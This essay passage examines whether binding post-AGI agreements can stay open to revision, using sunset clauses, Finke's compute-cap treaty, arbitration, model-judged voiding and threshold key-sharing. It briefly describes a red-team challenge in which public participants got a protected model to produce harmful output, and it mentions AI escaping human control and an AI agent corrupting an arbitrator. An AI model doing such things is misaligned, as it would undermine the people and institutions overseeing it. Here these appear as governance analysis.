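The best defence of binding later generations is that it may preserve their options. This defence does not depend on their consent, which they cannot give to any of the alternatives either, including one in which the founders entrench nothing. Jefferson assumed that each generation would be free once its predecessors stopped binding it. But if technology allows a ruler to take permanent control, a generation that entrenches nothing may leave its successors to whoever seizes power first. With a 1% chance of such a seizure each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. A rule that reliably prevented it would deny each generation one option and might preserve all the others. *AGI and Lock-in* treats very stable institutions as a possible existential risk, but also says that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive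 in the long run.

Declining to decide can be just as final as deciding. If the founders leave a devastating weapon unregulated, their successors may be born into a world where several governments have it. They can still vote to ban it, but the ban won't undo its invention. If nobody sets rules for the resources of space, the first arrivals may take most of them, leaving little for a later generation that would have preferred to share.

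Gosseries calls constitutions double-edged swords because a clause that protects future people from harm also limits what they can decide. But clauses differ in whom they restrain and for whose benefit. Japan's constitution extends some rights to future generations, and environmental clauses in Norway's and Bolivia's do something similar. Such provisions mainly restrain people now alive for the sake of those who come later, whereas a clause that guarantees a party's share of power forever restrains later people for the sake of the founders and their heirs. In *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, Gosseries (2014) considers how far concern between generations can justify making a constitution hard to change. That concern would support the first kind of clause much better than the second.

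Founders are poor judges of whether they are protecting later generations or imposing their own plans on them. Those who entrenched collective ownership in Portugal in 1976 presumably thought they were protecting later generations from exploitation. Later generations have more reason to accept a rule that stops anyone, including its authors, from taking permanent control than one that carries out its authors' plans. Even a rule against permanent control may need correction if its authors misunderstood the danger.

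### The people outside the room

Future generations cannot take part in a negotiation, but negotiators also leave out living people. Christopher Columbus returned from his first voyage across the Atlantic in March 1493. *Carving up the future*, an essay about decisions that AI may force on humanity, recalls that Spain and Portugal agreed within 15 months on how to divide the lands beyond Europe. The Treaty of Tordesillas of June 1494 let Spain claim lands west of a line in the Atlantic and Portugal claim those east of it. Neither country had maps of the Americas or knew that a continent was there. The treaty exempted any territory with a Christian ruler, which did not protect the millions of people who lived in the Americas and had no part in the agreement.

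The treaty benefited both crowns by helping them avoid a war over discoveries that neither could yet value. In this it resembled the early deals in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*. But a calculation of the surplus from such a deal covers only the two parties, and leaves out anyone who may already live on the 10,000 units they are dividing.

People who had not signed the treaty of 1494 could at least defy it. King Francis I of France is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world, and the French, English and Dutch all founded colonies in the Americas. The Mapuche kept Spain out of much of southern Chile for centuries. Even Portugal's settlers pushed far west of the line, and Spain accepted much of their advance in a new treaty in 1750. If machines had enforced the partition against everyone, the other European powers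 could not have founded their colonies, Portugal's settlers could not have crossed the line, and the Mapuche would have lost their independence.

Jefferson compared one generation's claim over the next to one nation's claim over another because he expected everyone to see that the second was absurd. In international law, the Vienna Convention says that a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Norland and Westmark could not justify binding other countries by saying that those countries were impossible to consult. They might still have a case for enforcing a limit on everyone if any country that exceeded it could endanger the rest, but they would have to accept the same limit themselves. A cap that gave each of them a million chips and every other country a thousand would look much more like the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered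 lands outside Europe between themselves.

### Choices and the conditions for choosing

Gosseries thinks each generation has a duty to leave certain institutions and basic rights to the next, but he distinguishes this from dictating how later people use them or whether they keep them. Waldron similarly contrasts a procedure with a ban on particular results. Both distinctions suggest that founders may secure the conditions under which later people choose, but should not choose for them. It is less clear whether democracy, basic rights and a weapons ban count as such conditions or as choices made for later people.

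Democracy seems the easiest case, because it lets later generations choose for themselves. A machine that stopped anyone from cancelling elections would prevent voters from abolishing democracy, but it would also protect everyone who voted after them. However, the machine would need rules about who may vote and what they may decide, and a permanent definition of the electorate would fix who gets to choose. An enforcer built in 1789 to protect American elections as they then were would have kept out almost all women and everyone held in slavery, and could have blocked the reforms that later admitted them. Future voters may face equally basic questions, such as whether a digital copy of a person gets a vote.

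Some basic rights also belong among the conditions. People who are enslaved, or whom the government jails for criticising it, cannot take part in political decisions. But the category is easy to expand. One party will add secure private property, and another, like Portugal's revolutionaries, will add public ownership of the factories, each claiming that nobody is free without it. Rubenfeld's method offers a partial answer. Machines could enforce only the core cases, such as a ban on owning human beings, and leave the contested ones to courts and voters. Waldron's objection is weakest for the core cases, since few reasonable people disagree about slavery today, though many people who considered themselves reasonable did in 1789.

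A ban on a weapon that could kill everyone removes an option that a later majority might want, but it also protects people's ability to make any later choices, since using the weapon once would end them all. *Carving up the future* suggests that people could agree to rule out a few outcomes, such as immortal sadistic dictators, long before they agree on what they want instead. Extinction would be an obvious addition to that list.

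The difficulty with a weapons ban lies more in how the founders enforce it. Whoever controlled an enforcer strong enough to stop every state from building the weapon could also decide many matters unrelated to weapons. The definition of the weapon could also cause trouble. A ban on engineered viruses, written broadly enough to be safe, might stop a later generation from making a vaccine it needed against a natural virus.

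## How could a binding agreement stay open to revision?

If a weapons ban stops people from making a vaccine, the parties need a way to correct it, but anyone who wants to dismantle the ban could use the same procedure. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to let parties fix their mistakes without making it easy for one of them to escape the agreement. Most have some precedent, although not with stakes this high.

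### Agreements that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. William MacAskill wants any major new institution for governing superintelligence to have one, so that its members would have to reauthorise the institution after a fixed period. A review clause is milder because it requires the parties to reconsider the agreement on a set date but lets it continue if they do nothing.

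Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, began on temporary terms. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone but wanted partners quickly. The interim agreements of 1964 gave it 60.1% of the votes, although important decisions also needed some votes from its allies. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40% and, after a transition, ended the American company COMSAT's management of the system.

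The United States, the stronger side, gave up control roughly on schedule, but it had always expected to. Everyone thought the American technical lead would shrink, so the allies were willing to wait. The United States gave up later influence in exchange for control over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. The interim terms stayed in force during the talks, so a delay did not leave the system without rules.

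AI could reverse this pattern. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, modelled on Intelsat, that gives the United States 52% of the votes. The parties would have to replace its interim terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States might be stronger five years after AGI than ever before. Amendments would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could also block any new terms it disliked.

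In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse warns that when a fixed-term agreement expires, the stronger side can demand better terms. Both sides may foresee this and race for position until the original deal collapses. In Moorhouse's model of a race between the United States and China, suppose the two countries agree to split 10,000 units evenly but must renegotiate when one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Each country is equally likely to be the one ahead. If they divide the surplus equally, the stronger side gets about 6,990 units and the weaker about 3,010.

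For governments as cautious as Moorhouse assumes, that prospect is worth as much as a guaranteed 4,590 units, slightly less than the 5,000 from a permanent even split and far more than the 100 from no deal. If the odds had shifted to 99%, it would be worth only about 2,050. These figures also assume that the two countries don't race before the renegotiation, although each could gain nearly 4,000 units by being the stronger one when it begins.

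States have used a treaty's last years to prepare for its expiry. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice to end it in December 1934, and its engineers spent much of that time designing battleships nearly twice the permitted size.

A review clause gives the parties less reason to race, because the old terms continue if they cannot agree on new ones. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which set aside rival claims to the continent, provided for a review after 30 years. Moorhouse notes that the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove, and that the review arguably made the treaty possible. When the 30 years ended in 1991, no government asked for the review, and the parties agreed that year to ban mining. It probably helped that nobody was close to making money from Antarctic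 minerals, and governments are unlikely to find restraint as easy with advanced AI.

### Agreements that end when the danger does

An agreement that ends on a fixed date ends whether or not it has done its job. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should loosen or end a cap on the computing power used to train AI, assuming that the NATO countries and China have signed it. None of the earlier weapons and environmental agreements Finke examined, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, specified what the parties would have to achieve for the treaty to end. Their terms for ending mainly covered what happens when a state wants to leave early.

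Finke then graded seven approaches. An accurate condition is one that tracks whether AI development has really become safe enough.

| What loosens the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | High | Low | The cap outlasts the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers prepare to race on that date |
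| Withdrawal in extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | States dispute whether a withdrawal is valid |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone stages an incident to keep the cap |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | A state whose participation is required refuses to join |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts and governments disagree about what is enough |
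| Conditions that the parties choose later | Not graded | Not graded | High | The parties never agree on them |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for loosening the cap, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people tried to make a protected AI model produce harmful output in ten cases. After about 3,000 hours of combined effort, nobody had succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the original test would have loosened the cap too early.

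Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions until later. The cap would last five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for loosening it, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to accept these conditions. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed themselves to research before they agreed on binding cuts. But because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose the restrictions at once.

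In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw on four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct, so a signatory could respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The plan depends heavily on what happens if the parties still disagree after five years. Finke would let them extend the cap by two years or end it. An extension seems to require their agreement, so a state that wanted to end the cap could reject every proposed condition and then reject the extension. If the cap continued by default, a state that benefited from it could keep it in place by rejecting every proposed condition.

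### Leaving decisions to later judges

Parties who cannot yet say what should happen can agree on who will decide later, and by what standard. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, describes five legal tools for doing this in agreements made before advanced AI arrives. The tools come mostly from contract law, which can rely on courts in a way that agreements between rival states cannot.

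The simplest tool is an option. A landowner might offer to sell an estate for $5,000 and accept $100 to keep the offer open for thirty days. The buyer then has a month to learn more before deciding. Westmark could sell Norland an option to raise both countries' caps to 1.2 million chips at any time in the next ten years. But Norland could only accept or decline those exact terms, and 1.2 million might be the wrong number by the time it decides.

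Courts can also release a party when an event destroys a basic assumption behind a contract. A builder need not finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down. But a shipowner who has agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran must still deliver it at the agreed price if war closes the Suez Canal and lengthens the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000. Treaty law has an equivalent rule on fundamental change of circumstances, which Hungary invoked without success. O'Keefe cites a legal scholar who knew of no case where a state had won in court by relying on it. These doctrines would release parties from very few bad deals.

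A contract can instead set a standard, such as "best efforts", for a court to apply to whatever happens. This works when the court has something to compare the conduct with. One American court enforced a duty to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because it could refer to normal practice in publishing. Another refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had no way to measure those efforts. A promise by Norland and Westmark to use their best efforts to update the cap would probably be too vague to enforce for the same reason.

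A renegotiation clause can specify what triggers new talks and what they must achieve. A 1994 model contract for exploration in Qatar required new talks if a change in the law affected the contractor's finances, and the talks had to preserve the "economic equilibrium" of the deal. But some tribunals have held that parties who must negotiate don't have to reach an agreement.

The remaining tool is to let a third party, such as an arbitrator, make a binding decision. O'Keefe suggests combining the tools. For example, if a new kind of chip appeared, either government could demand talks, and if the talks produced no agreement within six months, an arbitrator could set a new cap between limits fixed at the start. This arrangement would have dealt well with Norland's light-based processors, but it would also give both governments a reason to corrupt the arbitrator. *Law-Following AI 3* considers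 that a party's AI agent might do this illegally on its owner's behalf, and proposes building agents that obey the law partly to prevent it.

### Cancelling a deal that was unwise from the start

Moorhouse suggests a clause that would let a future AI model void a deal if it found that the parties had reasoned badly, given what they could have known when they signed. Bad luck would not be grounds for voiding it. A government that agreed to share resources and then won the race might regret its promise, but that would not make the promise a mistake. Courts already cancel some contracts that people signed under duress or on grossly unfair terms, but they rarely do so for poor judgement alone.

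The winner of the race would have a strong reason to present regret over the agreement as evidence of a mistake, and it might also have built the model that judges the claim. For another kind of deal, Moorhouse proposes that the parties choose a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the wording of the question in advance, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. These precautions would help, and agreeing on the wording is especially useful because small changes in wording have swayed models in legal experiments. But the parties cannot examine a model that does not yet exist, and by the time it does, one of them may control all the best developers.

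Even an honest model could make serious errors. In Moorhouse's example, an even split is worth 5,000 units to each side. A 5% chance that the model wrongly voids the deal and leaves the winner with everything would reduce the deal's value to about 4,110, and a 20% chance would reduce it to about 2,290.

Limiting the stakes avoids the need for a judge. Moorhouse suggests that society could forbid people to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, which would limit what they could lose in a foolish deal. The proposal concerns private deals, but states could also settle only part of what they are competing for. If the United States and China split 1,000 of the 10,000 units evenly and the winner took the rest, the loser would end up with about 500. On Moorhouse's assumptions, this prospect is worth about 2,180 units to each, so a deal covering a tenth of the resources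 would secure over 40% of the value of a full even split. However, the two countries would still race for the other 9,000 units.

### Seven keyholders

Another approach allows changes at any time, but only if several people approve them. Cryptographers can divide a digital key so that any five of seven holders can use it together, but no four can. Forethought proposes something similar for its AGI project, which would encrypt its AI models and give each founding member part of the key. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model. Norland and Westmark could divide the key that authorises new rules for their chips, much as some programmers already do for upgradeable smart contracts.

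The main choice is how many keys to require. Suppose each of seven keyholders has an 80% chance of backing a warranted change and a 20% chance of backing a harmful one. The table gives the chance that each kind of change passes, first if the keyholders decide independently, and then if there is a 10% chance that something makes all seven vote the same way.

| Keys required | Warranted, independent votes | Harmful, independent votes | Warranted, 10% chance of identical votes | Harmful, 10% chance of identical votes |
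|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 3.3% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 85% | 0.5% | 85% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 58% | 0.04% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.001% | 27% | 2.0% |

If the votes are independent, requiring five of the seven keys looks like a good compromise. Requiring all seven would stop almost every harmful change but also about four-fifths of the warranted ones. With five, a harmful proposal still has about a 0.5% chance of passing, so if one is made every year, the chance that at least one passes within a century is about 37%.

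Keyholders might vote alike because they all take advice from the same AI model, or because one government has bribed or threatened them all. If they always did, seven keyholders would be no safer than one. With a 10% chance of such a shared influence, requiring seven keys instead of five lowers the risk of a harmful change passing only from 2.4% to 2.0%, and still blocks most warranted changes. Finding keyholders with different advisers and interests would do more good than raising the threshold.

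Alliances cause a similar problem. If three of the seven keyholders always voted together and the other four voted independently, a harmful change that needed five keys would pass 3.6% of the time instead of 0.5%. The three allies could also block any change by themselves.

Norland and Westmark would probably each demand a veto. If every change required approval from both governments and three of the other five keyholders, a warranted change would pass about 60% of the time and a harmful one about 0.2%.

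Some votes also cannot be reversed. Keyholders who adopt a bad limit on chips can restore the old one, but if they decrypt an AI model and someone copies it, they cannot take back the copy.

### Who can change the revision rule?

A party that can easily change the revision rule can eventually change everything else. If any four keyholders could lower the threshold from five to four, four keys would always be enough. If any five could dismiss the other two and choose their replacements, a coalition of five could soon control all seven keys. After Congress in Honduras replaced the judges who interpreted the term limit, the ruling party did not need to amend it. The revision rule and the method of choosing keyholders therefore need at least as much protection as the terms the rule governs.

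*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* makes some provisions easier to change than others. The proposed treaty would ban the development of superintelligence and forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation. In an emergency, an official could change that threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of fifteen states approved it. Every party would have to accept any change to the treaty's purposes or voting procedures.

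The council can change the technical limits to keep up with AI, but this gives it considerable power. Ten members make a quorum and a majority of those voting is enough, so six states could change the threshold that determines what the treaty forbids. But amending the voting procedures might be nearly impossible, so a mistake in them could last as long as the treaty. If a hundred states had joined and each independently had a 99% chance of accepting an amendment, all of them would accept it only 37% of the time.

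Adding a rule to govern changes to the revision rule only moves the problem up a level. Some rule must still be the highest, and if nobody can change it, its flaws are permanent. If somebody can, the settlement depends on them.

A party that can choose who interprets a rule may not need to change it. Under Forethought's draft, an expert committee could decide when AGI has arrived, and its decision would start the five-year deadline for new terms. A clause that allows withdrawal after "extraordinary events" barely constrains a state that can decide for itself what is extraordinary, as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty. If a model decides whether a deal was unwise, whoever chooses the model may also control whether the deal survives.

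### How much revision will a rival accept?

Rivals will accept a revision rule only if the promise still reassures them. The earlier example of two states sharing a province roughly shows the limit. The declining state could expect 144 from fighting immediately, or 160 over two decades if the rising state kept its promise. If the revision rule released the rising state after the first decade, the declining state's share of the second decade's yield would fall from 80 to 28, and its total to 108. It should prefer the agreement to war only if it puts the chance of such a release below about 31%.

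Changes that need the declining state's consent do not add to that chance, unless its rival will be strong enough by then to force it to consent. The two states could therefore make technical details easy to revise and their shares of the yield much harder to change. Intelsat's founders did something like this when they required the permanent terms to protect members' existing investments.

The parties can also make leaving less dangerous for those who remain. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips. Other states could still use sabotage or military force to stop it from building superintelligence. These terms would let a government leave the treaty without letting it do what the treaty forbids, but a government determined to build superintelligence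 might give notice and then refuse to hand over its chips.

A state that wants more freedom to revise an agreement can also pay for it in advance. If the rising state gave up its entire share of the province's yield in the first decade, the declining state would already have 100 when revision became possible, and could then accept up to about a 69% chance of losing the original terms. At a 50% chance, the declining state could expect 154 and the rising state 46, both more than they could expect from war.
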